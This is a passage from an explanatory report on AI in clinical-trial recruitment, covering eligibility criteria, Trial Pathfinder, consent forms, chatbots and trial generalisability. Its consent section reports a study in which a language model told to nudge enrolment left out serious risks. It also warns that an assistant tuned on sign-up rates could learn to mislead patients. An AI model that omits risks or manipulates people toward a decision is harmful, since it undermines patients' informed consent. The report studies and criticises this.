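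Earlier research on eligibility by race gave mixed results. Riner and colleagues cite one cancer centre that found no difference, and a study of 16 community cancer programmes in which Black patients were about 1.5 times as likely as White patients to be ineligible because of other illnesses, but no more likely to be ineligible because of laboratory results. Racial differences in eligibility therefore seem to depend on the disease, the hospital and the criteria.

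A common obstacle for older people is performance status, a doctor's rating of how well a patient manages daily life. On the widely used ECOG scale, 0 means fully active, and 2 means able to look after oneself but not to work. Many cancer trials accept only patients rated 0 or 1. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance on performance status cites research in which clinicians gave people aged 65 and over worse scores than younger patients, although measurements showed no difference in physical activity between the two groups.

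Bans on other medicines also mainly exclude older people, who take more of them. The average cancer patient takes five long-term medicines for other conditions, according to the FDA's *Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria: Washout Periods and Concomitant Medications* (2026). A washout period, the gap that a protocol requires between a patient's last treatment and the trial drug, can exclude patients whose disease is advancing too fast for them to go without treatment.

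*Bridging the Generalizability Gap* (Williams, Horne and Freeman, 2026) reports that people aged 70 and over make up an estimated 42% of cancer patients but less than 10% of participants in trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. Eligibility criteria explain only part of this gap, because older people also have trouble reaching trial sites and may not hear about trials.

The criteria select healthier patients at any age. *The changing landscape of relapsed and/or refractory multiple myeloma (MM)* reviews evidence that up to 75% of people in routine care whose multiple myeloma had returned or resisted treatment would have failed the criteria for the main trials of their drugs. Poor kidney function was often the reason. Those who failed had a 50% higher risk of death than those who met the criteria.

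Other criteria are practical, such as speaking a particular language or having seen a specialist recently. They can make a trial easier to run, and a recent examination can confirm the diagnosis. But they can also exclude many of the patients a search tool finds. In Cleveland Clinic's heart trial, 12 of the 30 candidates the software found had no connection with a heart failure specialist. If the protocol had required such a connection, a perfect matcher would have excluded all 12, while routine screening would probably have lost only one of its 14 candidates.

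### Protective criteria and copied ones

An eligibility criterion protects people if there is good reason to think the drug would harm those it excludes. For example, a drug that the kidneys clear can build up to a dangerous level in someone with weak kidneys, so excluding such people from its trial protects them. The same exclusion may serve no purpose in a trial of a drug that leaves the body another way. Whether a criterion is protective or unnecessary therefore depends on the drug.

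The FDA accepts conventional laboratory limits in the first human trial of a new type of drug because nobody yet knows which organs the drug may damage. By phase III, the sponsor has data from earlier participants and can relax limits that turned out to be unnecessary, but this often doesn't happen. The FDA cites an analysis of company-sponsored cancer trials in which laboratory criteria varied little over time, which suggests that sponsors carried them forward from early trials to late ones. Williams and colleagues warn that a team that reuses an old protocol can also repeat its bias.

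Language models could make it easier to copy exclusions from existing protocols. Knapen and colleagues describe AutoTrial, a system that drafts eligibility criteria and explains its reasoning, which its developers evaluated on more than 70,000 trials. They report that its drafts are fluent and clinically accurate. But if developers judge such a system by how closely its drafts resemble existing protocols, it will score well for repeating exclusions that nobody has re-examined.

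Sponsors also have a reason to keep strict criteria, since sicker participants have more medical problems during a trial, and these could make a drug look dangerous. The FDA replies that randomisation deals with this, because sicker people enter both groups. But randomisation does not protect a participant whose kidneys can't clear the drug, so limits based on a specific danger are still necessary.

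### Second tests, waivers and opinions

Kim and colleagues found that 29.5% of the lung cancer trials had criteria that let investigators exclude patients on subjective grounds, such as an opinion that the patient would not follow the protocol. In a study of trials from 2006 to 2010 that Riner and colleagues cite, African American patients were more likely than White patients to be ineligible because of mental status or expected non-compliance, but not because of other illnesses. A language model would not necessarily remove this bias, because it may treat a doctor's note of "poor compliance" as a fact about the patient.

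Staff can also use discretion in a patient's favour. Suppose Ruth's trial requires a kidney score of at least 30 and she scores 29. A coordinator who thinks she would do well might repeat the test a week later, or ask the sponsor for a waiver, which is permission to enrol someone who fails a criterion. Software that applies the limit literally would drop her from the list, and the coordinator might never learn that she missed it by one point.

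Whether strict software is fairer depends on who was getting second tests. Suppose borderline patients have a 50% chance of passing each time. If staff repeat every failed test once in group A but only half of those in group B, 75% of A's borderline patients will get in, compared with 62.5% of B's. Software that accepts only the first result would admit 50% of each group, which is equal but worse for both. If the software alerted staff to every near miss and they always repeated the test, 75% of each group would get in.

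That arithmetic leaves out safety. Repeating a test admits some people whose kidney function really is below the limit but whose second result happens to be above it, and a waiver admits such people knowingly. If the limit protects participants, neither practice helps the people it admits. The FDA suggests that sponsors consider writing repeat tests into the protocol where appropriate. Everyone near the limit would then have the same right to a second test, and programmers could build the rule into a matcher.

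Researchers make similar choices when they turn criteria into code. When patients had several test results, Riner and colleagues used the healthiest albumin and creatinine values. A hospital that programmed its matcher to use the latest values would exclude more people under the same protocol. A hospital could study the effect of automation by recording who received second tests and waivers before and after it adopted a matcher.

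### Trial Pathfinder

A sponsor that wants to relax its criteria has to guess how the change would affect the trial's result. Trial Pathfinder, an open-source program, estimates this from records of patients who have already taken the drug. Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021). In Siranosian's *A conversation with James Zou* (2022), Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who helped develop the program, said he had not thought about eligibility until he discussed the project with clinical collaborators. Some of his partners worked at the drug company Genentech.

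The developers used US health records of 61,094 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, to imitate completed trials. The program finds patients who received either the trial's new treatment or its comparison treatment in ordinary care, and keeps those who meet the trial's original eligibility criteria. Doctors chose these patients' treatments, so the two groups may differ from the start. Researchers correct for this by weighting patients so that the groups are similar on recorded characteristics. The program then calculates a hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates. A ratio of 0.8 means the rate is 20% lower with the new treatment.

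The program repeats the calculation with different combinations of criteria and gives each criterion a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion, taken over every order in which the criteria could be added. Removing one criterion at a time would be misleading, because two criteria may exclude the same people, and removing either one alone would then change nothing.

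| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Kidney limit only | 0.80 |
| Performance status only | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.76 |

Adding the kidney limit first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the hazard ratio by 0.02, so its Shapley value is +0.01. Adding performance status lowers the ratio by 0.06 if it comes first and by 0.04 if it comes second, so its value is −0.05. The method keeps criteria with negative values, which make the drug look more effective, and drops the rest, so here it would drop the kidney limit. The trial could then admit more patients, and its estimated hazard ratio would improve from 0.76 to 0.74.

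Only about 30% of the lung cancer patients who had received the treatments met the original trial criteria, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*. Several common criteria, including laboratory limits, hardly affected the hazard ratio. Relaxing the criteria as the program recommended more than doubled the number of eligible patients, and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* reports a rise of 0.05 instead, apparently by mistake. The direction matters because a fall suggests that the excluded patients benefited at least as much as the others.

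#### A harder test in myeloma

The drug company Sanofi later tried the method on nine phase III trials for multiple myeloma, using two US databases. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024) reports much weaker results. Imitation trials with the original criteria should have reproduced the benefits found in the real trials, but they did so with statistical significance for only three of the nine trials in one database, Flatiron Health, and one in the other, Optum. In the real CASTOR trial, the new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by 61% (a hazard ratio of 0.39). The Flatiron records gave a ratio of 1.08, which suggests no benefit.

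If the records cannot reproduce a known effect, small changes in the estimate are weak evidence of which criteria are safe to drop. The results also differed between the two databases. Optum's records supported relaxing the exclusions for HIV, heart problems and lung disease, while Flatiron's were inconclusive. Flatiron's supported keeping the limit on performance status, which Optum did not record. About 40% of the Flatiron patients also had no performance score, and the researchers counted them as eligible. Across the nine trials, the recommended changes increased the number of eligible Flatiron patients by about 20%, from 2,151 to 2,577, a smaller gain than in lung cancer.

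Lung cancer records may suit the method better. *Real-World Emulation of Landmark Lung Cancer Trials* used a cancer registry to imitate four major trials and came close to their results. That supports using such records to study patients who met the criteria, but it doesn't show that the estimates hold for patients who didn't. *Data-driven trial design* (Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026) applied a modified version of the method to trials in asthma and chronic lung disease.

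#### Another proxy objective

Trial Pathfinder also optimises a proxy. A trial's designers want to admit everyone who can safely take part while still getting a clear answer, whereas the program selects criteria that enlarge the pool without worsening the estimated hazard ratio. Some improvement in that ratio may be due to chance, because the method keeps the criteria that happen to lower it. If it chooses and tests the criteria on the same patients, it will tend to overstate how well they work.

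A more serious problem is that the records include only people whom doctors decided to treat. Suppose 1,000 patients have kidney function below a trial's limit, and doctors gave the drug to the 50 who seemed strongest. If those 50 did well, the program might recommend dropping the limit, even though the other 950 might not tolerate the drug. Weighting the data can correct for this only if someone recorded what made the 50 seem stronger.

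The hazard ratio also leaves out many harms. A drug could extend life equally well in people with strong and weak kidneys but put far more of those with weak kidneys in hospital. The Sanofi team concluded that sponsors need a separate safety analysis before they relax a criterion, and warned that routine care and trials record side effects differently. The objective doesn't measure who gains access either, and the team recommended checking separately how a change affects patients of different ages, sexes and races.

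Keeping a strict criterion also has risks. Riner and colleagues point out that doctors already give newly approved pancreatic cancer drugs to patients the trials excluded. A trial with close monitoring and a comparison group is a better place than ordinary practice to find out whether the drugs harm those patients.

A real trial with few exclusions provides more direct evidence about enrolment. Pragmatica-Lung, run by the US cancer research network SWOG, enrolled 838 people with advanced lung cancer. Of these, 22% were non-White and 13% were Black, and SWOG says the group closely resembled the US population. The trial was also designed to open at as many sites as possible, so its looser criteria may explain only part of the result.

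### The FDA's three guidances for cancer trials

In July 2026, the FDA finalized three guidances that ask sponsors to justify common exclusions from cancer trials. RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* reports that they cover performance status, laboratory values and washout periods.

The guidance on laboratory values recommends using a test result to exclude people only when this is clearly necessary for safety. It also recommends limits that suit the drug, allow for natural differences between groups, and loosen as evidence accumulates. For example, drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm are more dangerous when potassium is low. Protocols often require a normal potassium level, which also excludes people whose level is slightly high. Setting only a minimum level would protect the same patients and exclude fewer people.

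For washout periods, the FDA prefers evidence of recovery to a fixed wait. A protocol could require a particular blood test to have returned to normal, for example, instead of requiring 14 days since the last treatment. The FDA says sponsors that keep a fixed wait should explain why. It also advises excluding people for taking another medicine only if a known or predicted interaction would endanger them, and suggests adjusting a dose as an alternative. It discourages vague exclusions, and clearer ones should help software as well as staff. But matching software may find a rule based on recovery harder to apply than one based on dates, because the patient's record must contain a recent test.

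The 2024 draft on performance status advised sponsors to include patients with an ECOG score of 2 unless they had a scientific or clinical reason not to. Sponsors worried about their results could enrol these patients but leave them out of the main analysis. The final version keeps the idea of separate groups for patients with lower scores and recommends assessing how well participants function during the trial, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Three Guidances to Broaden Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility* (2026). The ASCO Post's *FDA releases final guidances to expand participation in cancer clinical trials* adds that some patients score badly because of the cancer itself and may improve once they join, which is one reason to include them. The MRCT Center, a clinical trial policy research group, opposed any use of performance status as an eligibility criterion, calling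 the scales outdated and highly subjective.

The FDA's new guidances are not binding, and sponsors may take another approach that satisfies the law. Sponsors were slow to adopt earlier advice. *Call to action* found that only 10% of pancreatic cancer trials followed recommendations on measuring kidney function, although compliance with modernised criteria in general had improved over time. The new guidances also cover only cancer. The FDA says that many of the ideas on laboratory values and other medicines may apply more widely, but the sponsor of Ruth's heart-failure trial would have to decide for itself whether to use them.

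## What does pressure to enrol do to informed consent?

A patient who meets every criterion still has to agree to join. By the time someone explains the heart-failure trial to Ruth, the sponsor has paid to find her and the site is counting on her to enrol. Both want her to agree, and so would a software company whose fee depends on enrolment.

Ruth's consent is valid only if she is mentally capable of making the decision, has the relevant information, understands it and decides freely. The information includes the trial's purpose, its risks and burdens, and the treatment she could have instead. Understanding takes more than reading the form. She should know, for instance, that chance will decide whether she gets the new drug. To decide freely, she must be able to refuse without pressure and without losing her usual care.

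The consent rate, the share of people asked who agree, doesn't measure any of these conditions. Good explanations and pressure can both raise it. A fall can be a good sign if people who would once have signed without noticing a risk now notice it and decline.

### Better understanding without more sign-ups

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding and willingness to join separately. The researchers asked 334 US adults to imagine being patients and randomly gave each one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention trial. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used the 21-page long form in a real study. The researchers made the 14-page medium form by cutting repetition, simplifying the language and putting the risks in tables. The three-page short form followed a summary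 template that the FDA proposed in 2024. Participants then answered 14 questions without looking back at the text.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 66% | 79% | 69% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31% | 68% | 57% |
| Understood randomisation | 57% | 74% | 71% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93% | 96% | 96% |
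| Likely or very likely to join | 29% | 19% | 19% |

The medium form clearly produced the best comprehension scores. The differences in willingness to join could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the best-understood form attracted more people. A recruiter who chose a form by sign-ups alone would have picked the long one. Asking people whether they understood is also a poor check, because nearly everyone felt well informed whichever form they had read, including the group that got a third of the answers wrong.

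The participants were healthy people reading alone, and a good conversation with a coordinator might have closed the gap. The test also partly measured memory. Even so, the study is good evidence that plainer text helps and that cutting too much loses the benefit, since the three-page form did not score significantly better than the 21-page one. The results also show that poor understanding predates AI. In earlier studies from around the world that Emanuel and colleagues cite, only 53.1% of answers about randomisation and 38.5% of answers about risks were correct.

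Plainer writing did not remove the differences between groups. White participants and those with postgraduate degrees were more likely to score well, and the researchers report no gain from the medium form among less educated and minority participants. Those groups were small (only 11 Black participants read the medium form), so the study could easily have missed a benefit. For someone who speaks another language, simpler English removes only part of the barrier. An interpreter also lets that person ask questions, which a translated form alone does not.

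### Worse consent and a different mix of people

Pressure to enrol can lead people to join a trial on the basis of poor information. It can also skew who ends up in the trial, because some people refuse and others are never asked. Either problem can occur without the other.

Suppose staff approach 100 people from each of two groups and explain the trial fully. Sixty people from group A agree and 30 from group B, so B makes up a third of those enrolled. The recruiters then introduce an assistant that plays down the side effects. Now 45 people from B agree, while the number from A stays the same. The trial fills faster and is more representative, with B's share rising to 43%, but 15 people have joined because the assistant played down the side effects.

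Better consent can also skew who enrols. A frank account of a bleeding risk improves consent, but it may put off more older patients than younger ones, which would make the enrolled group younger. That doesn't justify hiding the risk, though staff may need to approach more older patients. A coordinator who skips everyone who needs an interpreter also keeps those patients out, even though nobody has been misled.

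### Searching records before asking

Prescreening takes place before anyone has mentioned the trial to the patients, as it did for the 4,476 people in MAPS-LLM.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets researchers use identifiable records if the patient has authorised it in writing. Researchers can also ask an IRB or a privacy board to waive the authorisation. The board must find that the use poses minimal risk to privacy, and that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver and the records. HIPAA also lets researchers look through records while preparing a study, provided they do not take the information away from the hospital.

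There is a good case for such waivers. Asking thousands of people for permission to check whether they might qualify would take longer than checking. It could also skew the pool. In the Emory study, frequent visitors were more likely to answer the hospital's messages, so requiring permission first would probably favour them too.

But a waiver covers only the use of the records. Ruth has not agreed to take part in anything, and she may be alarmed when a stranger who already knows about her heart phones her. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) recommends that hospitals decide in advance who may see identifiable data, when staff may re-identify a patient, and how a doctor or coordinator will verify each match. It treats the software's list as support for a decision, not as automatic recruitment. In Australia, CT:IQ's *Using AI in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) also requires legal and ethical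 authorisation for using AI on health records.

The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for IRBs, goes further for studies that test AI itself. It advises committees to consider what a reasonable person would want to know, and whether the use of AI warrants seeking consent even if the study would otherwise qualify for a waiver. The same test would make sense for recruitment, since many patients would probably want to know that software had read years of their notes, even if they had no objection.

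### Consent forms rewritten by language models

Language models could make consent forms easier to read at very little cost. According to the MRCT Center, *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, May 2026) reviews seven uses: glossaries, plain-language rewriting, visual aids, formatting for accessibility, translation, checks of understanding, and chatbots. The checks include teach-back, in which patients explain the study in their own words. The models' main faults are invented statements, omissions and bias between demographic groups.

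Omissions are particularly hard for patients to detect. A patient reading a smooth summary can't notice that it leaves out a risk she has never heard of, though she would notice a clumsy sentence. Readability scores don't detect omissions either, because they depend on the length of words and sentences.

Research on consent to surgery shows that a form can become easier to read without explaining the risks any better. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, describes a test in which GPT-4 rewrote forms from 15 US academic medical centres and lowered the median reading level from grade 13.9 (university level) to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model's edits shortened the sentences and improved two measures of readability, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before. The review also covers studies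 in plastic, oral and general surgery that reported shorter or more readable documents, but none showed that patients understood more.

The best-known test in clinical trials used GPT-4 to turn consent forms for cancer studies into summaries for patients. Knapen and colleagues report that more than 80% of people surveyed said the summaries improved their understanding and increased their interest. However, Emanuel and colleagues' participants felt equally well informed whether they scored 66% or 79%, so self-reported understanding is weak evidence of what people actually learned. Greater interest is not evidence of better consent either. GPT-4 also made errors when it went beyond the source text. The project also used the model to write multiple-choice questions that test patients' understanding (Waters, 2025, *AI meets informed consent*). These questions may prove more useful than the summaries,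 because they can reveal a misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it.

Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, used a different model to draft whole consent forms. Adrian Zai, one of the team, warns in *Ethical Considerations if AI Tools Are Used for Informed Consent* that a generated document may unintentionally emphasise some parts of a study and play down others. Zai wants clinical researchers, ethicists and regulatory staff to review every such form.

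Patients given an AI summary alongside the existing consent form may read only the summary. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which people given a short summary routinely ignored the full form. The summary therefore has to include every serious risk, even though the full text remains available.

Some proposals aim to save time as well. *From matching to facilitation*, a 2026 paper, suggests using AI to "reduce the consent burden", which it describes as a 90-minute transfer of information. The tools would give patients readable summaries, visit schedules and plain comparisons with standard care. Ruth might well benefit from reading these at home before the appointment. But if the hospital judged the tools by minutes saved, it would be adopting another proxy, one that improves whenever a patient asks fewer questions.

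### Chatbots that answer questions

A chatbot can answer Ruth's own questions, which a consent form can't. She may also ask it things she would be embarrassed to ask her cardiologist. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, point out that some people defer to authority or want to seem like model participants, which can compromise their consent.

Their chatbot, RESPECT, is the one mentioned earlier that draws on approved documents. It filters out questions beyond its scope, and the researchers also wanted it to decline some questions it could answer. If Ruth asks whether she should join, a reassuring reply might be accurate and still sway her decision.

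The team tested RESPECT on 36 legitimate questions about a low-risk study of cognitive impairment and on 100 questions it should refuse. They compared it with GPT-4 working directly from the consent form.

| | RESPECT | RESPECT without its filter | GPT-4 with the consent form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper refusals, out of 100 | 97 | 94 | 90 |
| Legitimate questions answered, out of 36 | 25 | 31 | 36 |

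The filter prevented three improper answers and blocked six proper ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the study, and Giorgi and colleagues suggest that riskier trials may justify more refusals. GPT-4's answers were also closer to the correct ones when the team reworded the questions, scoring 0.90 against 0.71 for RESPECT on a scale from 0 to 1. A sponsor that judged chatbots by how many questions they answered would choose GPT-4, which gave ten improper answers. But a patient who asks about a side effect and gets a refusal is no better informed unless staff follow up.

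Five members of the research team rated RESPECT's answers, mostly above 4 out of 5. No prospective participant used RESPECT, so the test doesn't show whether people understood the study better or felt freer to refuse. Giorgi and colleagues cite research in which models did well on medical tasks by themselves but did not help members of the public make better decisions. Voice agents that phone patients add another difficulty because a listener cannot reread a sentence about risk.

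### Has anyone tested an assistant built to persuade?

Two 2026 studies come close. Both instructed a language model to encourage people to join and then examined the result.

A German team gave ChatGPT-5 the details of a first-in-human cancer trial and had it write three consent texts, one with standard instructions, one with instructions to be strictly neutral, and one with instructions to nudge patients subtly towards enrolment. TU Braunschweig's *New paper* (2026) reports that the nudged version stressed close monitoring, reversibility and the value of contributing to science, but left out serious risks that the other two disclosed, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm. Omitting these risks is a more basic failure than the university's description of small shifts in language suggests, because a patient who never learns about the bleeding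 risk lacks information that valid consent requires.

The study covered one trial and three texts, and nobody made a decision based on the texts. It shows that a model can leave out serious risks when asked to favour enrolment. How often this happens and whether the texts would have persuaded readers remain open questions.

*Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* (Chuan, 2026) measured readers' reactions. The researchers had GPT-4o write new answers, of up to 50 words each, to 11 common questions about clinical trials from hospital websites. They told the model that the goal was to encourage participation by giving positive evidence and addressing concerns. The new answers were easier to read, at grade 7 instead of grade 11, and much more positive in tone. One of the researchers checked them for accuracy.

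Encouragement made GPT-4o's answers warmer, but it did not make people more willing to join a trial. Of the 220 US adults who read GPT-4o's answers, 16% changed from "no" or "don't know" to "yes" when asked whether they would join, compared with 18% of the 220 who read the hospitals' own answers. Attitudes improved slightly more with GPT-4o, by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.13, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

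The larger gains in attitude came from people whom trials often miss. Black readers improved by 0.36 points more with GPT-4o, and readers aged 65 and over by 0.87 points more. Chuan considers this promising, and it may be, if the hospitals' stiff answers had been needlessly putting these people off. But only 21 readers were 65 or over, and the effect did not differ significantly by race overall. The study also didn't test what readers understood, so it can't distinguish those whom the new text rightly reassured from those who overlooked a risk.

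Nobody appears to have tested an assistant tuned on enrolment figures with patients deciding about a real trial. The danger that it would learn to mislead them is therefore an inference from the German example and from Goodhart's law, since the consent rate doesn't measure understanding. Chuan's result is a reason not to assume that such an assistant would persuade people well. But GPT-4o had one general instruction and no feedback, whereas a system that tried thousands of wordings and kept the ones that got replies could become far more effective.

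IRBs have rules that should limit such experiments. Chapman University (2024) treats recruitment as the beginning of the consent process and requires approval for any change to the materials. The University of North Carolina at Greensboro's *IRB Recruitment Guide* (2026) requires approval of advertisements, emails and verbal scripts, none of which may mislead or coerce. These rules suit a fixed text, but a committee cannot read in advance every message that a model will compose for each patient. Even for ordinary persuasion techniques, *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (2023) concluded that neither trial teams nor ethics committees were well equipped to judge what is acceptable.

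### Mistaking research for treatment

A patient can know all the facts about a trial and still believe that its procedures are chosen for their own benefit, as ordinary treatment would be. This belief is called the therapeutic misconception. Ruth's doctor normally adjusts her pills to suit her, but in the trial the protocol sets the dose, she is assigned to a group at random, and some of the scans are done only to answer the research question.

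Participants can reasonably hope to benefit, since the new drug may work, but they are mistaken if they think the trial is designed around them individually. Chuan's survey illustrates how easily a recruiter can reward this misconception. It measured attitudes partly by agreement with the statement "My participation in a clinical trial will improve my health", and counted stronger agreement as a better attitude. Agreement with the set of statements that included this one rose from 5.17 to 5.34 out of 7 across all readers, with no significant difference between the two versions. Tuning a model to raise that score would reward it for strengthening the misconception.

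The wording of recruitment software might also contribute. If Ruth reads that an AI system has "matched" her with a trial, she could reasonably take this as advice that the drug suits her, when the software has only checked her records against the protocol. The nudged German text carried a similar risk, because intensive monitoring sounds like better care. A well-designed assistant could make this misunderstanding less likely. RESPECT, for example, consistently emphasised that the study's results were not intended for diagnosis.

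### Who gains when a patient signs

Sponsors commonly pay a site a set amount for each participant to cover staff time and tests. Suppose the payment is $6,000 and the site's costs are $5,500, which leaves $500. The sponsor then adds a $500 bonus for each participant who signs by the end of the month. The site makes $1,000 if Ruth signs on the 30th, but only $500 if she takes the form home to think and signs a week later.

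A conscientious coordinator may ignore a payment for each enrolment, particularly if the money goes to the hospital. But a software vendor paid per enrolment has a reason to keep whichever script produces more signatures, and that script then reaches every patient at every site. It could mislead patients even if no one intended it to. This argument rests on incentives, though, and showing how much harm results would require studies that compare patients' understanding under different payment schemes.

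Paying sites and recruitment agencies for each patient they enrol also discourages them from approaching patients who need an interpreter. Paying for the interpreter separately would remove this disincentive without offering anyone more money for obtaining a patient's consent.

### What ethics committees can check

The most direct treatment of these problems is the MRCT Center's *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* (2026), an article by Rentzepis, Snyder, Baker and Bierer in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. It examines AI in five domains of recruitment and relates each use to the ethical principles it affects. Its recommendations are for IRBs, regulators, and the investigators, sponsors and companies that build or use the tools. Rentzepis and colleagues accept that AI can save time and money and might make study groups more representative, but note that formal guidance on its use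 in recruitment is limited and that nobody has yet defined best practice. The interests of sponsors and patients conflict most at consent, where the sponsor gains from speed and the patient bears the consequences of a hurried decision.

Snyder, Baker and Bierer also led the 2025 framework for IRBs, which includes a practical checklist for AI used in running a trial. The IRB should find out whether the protocol describes the AI's role, how the developers validated it for that purpose, and how the team has dealt with possible bias in recruitment and eligibility checks. It should also find out who is accountable for problems and whether a person can review or override the software.

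As the MRCT Center acknowledges, the checklist has a large limitation because AI used to administer research could fall outside an IRB's remit. A committee might therefore approve every line of a leaflet but never see the instructions given to the chatbot that discusses it with patients. The German team would close this gap by making neutrality the default and prohibiting instructions that favour recruitment. It also wants independent scrutiny of how developers tune the models, records of prompts and outputs that an ethics committee can audit, and an explicit statement of which kinds of influence are permissible. *Accountability for large language models in health care* adds that patients should know when AI has shaped the information they receive.

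Chatbots could make consent conversations easier to oversee. Emanuel and colleagues point out that IRBs review the written form but do not oversee what staff tell patients in conversation. A hospital can save a chatbot's conversations, subject to privacy safeguards, and a committee could read a sample to check whether the answers mentioned the serious risks. Giorgi and colleagues say that IRBs still lack guidance on overseeing consent tools whose answers vary between conversations. According to the MRCT Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Clinical Research*, a task force run by the center and WCG, a company that provides IRB review, began work in February 2026 on guidance for AI in trial administration, including recruitment and outreach.

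## When does a skewed trial give the wrong answer?

A trial can enrol an unrepresentative group and still get a treatment's average benefit right. Its average is biased for the people who will use the treatment only if some groups respond differently from others, which statisticians call effect modification, and the trial enrols those groups out of proportion. Generalisability is the extent to which a trial's result holds for people outside the trial.

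### How large the error is

The average effect in a population depends on how large each group is and how much the treatment helps it. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, write it as a sum over the groups. A trial's own average is the same sum with the trial's shares in place of the population's, and subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

population effect = sum of (population share × effect in the group)

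bias = sum of ((trial share − population share) × effect in the group)

Suppose a heart-failure drug lowers the risk of a hospital stay by 4 percentage points in group A and by 1 point in group B. If A makes up 70% of patients and B 30%, the average reduction is 0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 1 = 3.1 points. In a trial that enrols 95% from A and 5% from B, the average reduction would be 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 points, which is 0.75 points too high. With two groups, the bias is the difference between A's share of the trial and its share of patients (0.25) times the difference in effect between the groups (3 points), so there is no bias if either difference is zero.

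Doctors often convert such results into a number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit. The trial data give 26, but the correct figure for the population is 32.

The error is much larger for group B's patients. They gain 1 point, so 100 of them must take the drug for one to benefit, and a doctor who relied on the trial's average would overstate their benefit almost fourfold. Even a representative trial's average of 3.1 would overstate it. Enrolling patients in the same proportions as the population corrects the average, but group B's patients also need a separate result.

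Leaving a small group out of a trial barely changes the average result. Williams and colleagues report that African Americans make up 14% of the US population but less than 6% of trial participants. If a drug helped them by 3 points less than everyone else, underrepresenting them by about 8 percentage points would shift the average benefit by only about a quarter of a point. The main loss is information about how the drug affects that group.

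Recruiting faster doesn't remove the bias. If the trial enrolled 100,000 people in the same 95:5 mix, its margin of error would shrink to about half a point, and its confidence interval would probably exclude the correct answer of 3.1.

All this assumes that participants from group B respond to the treatment like other patients in group B. That may be untrue if, for example, a hospital recruits only those who visit often enough to answer its messages.

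### Relative and absolute benefit

Whether two groups respond differently can depend on how researchers measure the response. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with data on blood pressure drugs, which multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. Among people at moderate risk, the drugs cut the risk from 20% to 12%, so doctors had to treat 13 people to prevent one stroke. Among people at mild risk, the drugs cut it from 1.5% to 0.9%, so doctors had to treat 167. The relative benefit was the same, but the absolute benefit was about 13 times as large in the moderate-risk group.

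If a treatment's relative benefit is the same for healthier and sicker patients, a trial whose strict criteria select healthier patients will estimate it correctly but understate the absolute benefit for sicker people. A doctor can correct for this by applying the relative benefit to a patient's own risk, but only if the relative benefit is in fact the same, which the trial may not have tested in sicker patients.

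Numbers needed to treat are especially easy to misuse. The numbers for the two groups of blood pressure patients are 13 and 167, and averaging them by group size gives about 95. Averaging the reductions in risk first and then converting the result gives the correct number for both groups together, which is 22. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023), in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, add that the number changes with the length of follow-up and that researchers usually publish it without a margin of error.

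Results for a single treatment group, such as how long people on the new drug survived, depend on who enrolled even more than comparisons between groups do. Random assignment supports those comparisons, but it doesn't support predictions about how patients elsewhere will do. *Treatment group-specific inferences in Phase III Randomized Oncology Trials* found that most published phase III cancer trials nonetheless draw inferences from individual treatment groups.

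### What fifty people can show

A skewed trial also gives an imprecise answer for the group it under-enrols. If the group's risk of the event is near 20% and half of its participants get each treatment, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 80 ÷ √*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of participants from that group. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that.

In a trial of 1,000 people, a 5% share gives group B 50 participants and a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. A 30% share gives it 300 participants and a margin of about 9 points. Having 300 participants could be enough to detect a serious harm, but neither 50 nor 300 is enough to distinguish a benefit of 1 point from one of 4. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,700 participants from group B alone. Even the trial as a whole has a margin of 5 points, so a sponsor testing a drug with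 these effects would need a larger trial.

Readers can easily mistake an imprecise result for evidence that a drug doesn't work in a small group. Msaouel and colleagues give the example of COSMIC-313, a kidney cancer trial that added a third drug to a two-drug treatment. Among patients at intermediate risk, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85), a clear benefit. Among those at poor risk it was 1.04, but the interval was wide (0.65 to 1.69) because only 67 of them had progressed or died. That interval includes a benefit almost as large as the one estimated for the intermediate-risk group, yet the trial's conclusion was that only intermediate-risk patients should get the third drug.

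The same review found that 57.2% of the subgroup comparisons presented at two of ASCO's annual cancer meetings were inconclusive, while 41.4% pointed to similar relative effects and 1.6% suggested a difference. Of the conclusive comparisons, about 96% pointed to similar effects. This is some evidence that relative effects often carry over between the groups that cancer trials enrol, but it is little evidence about people whom the eligibility criteria kept out.

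### Reweighting the participants

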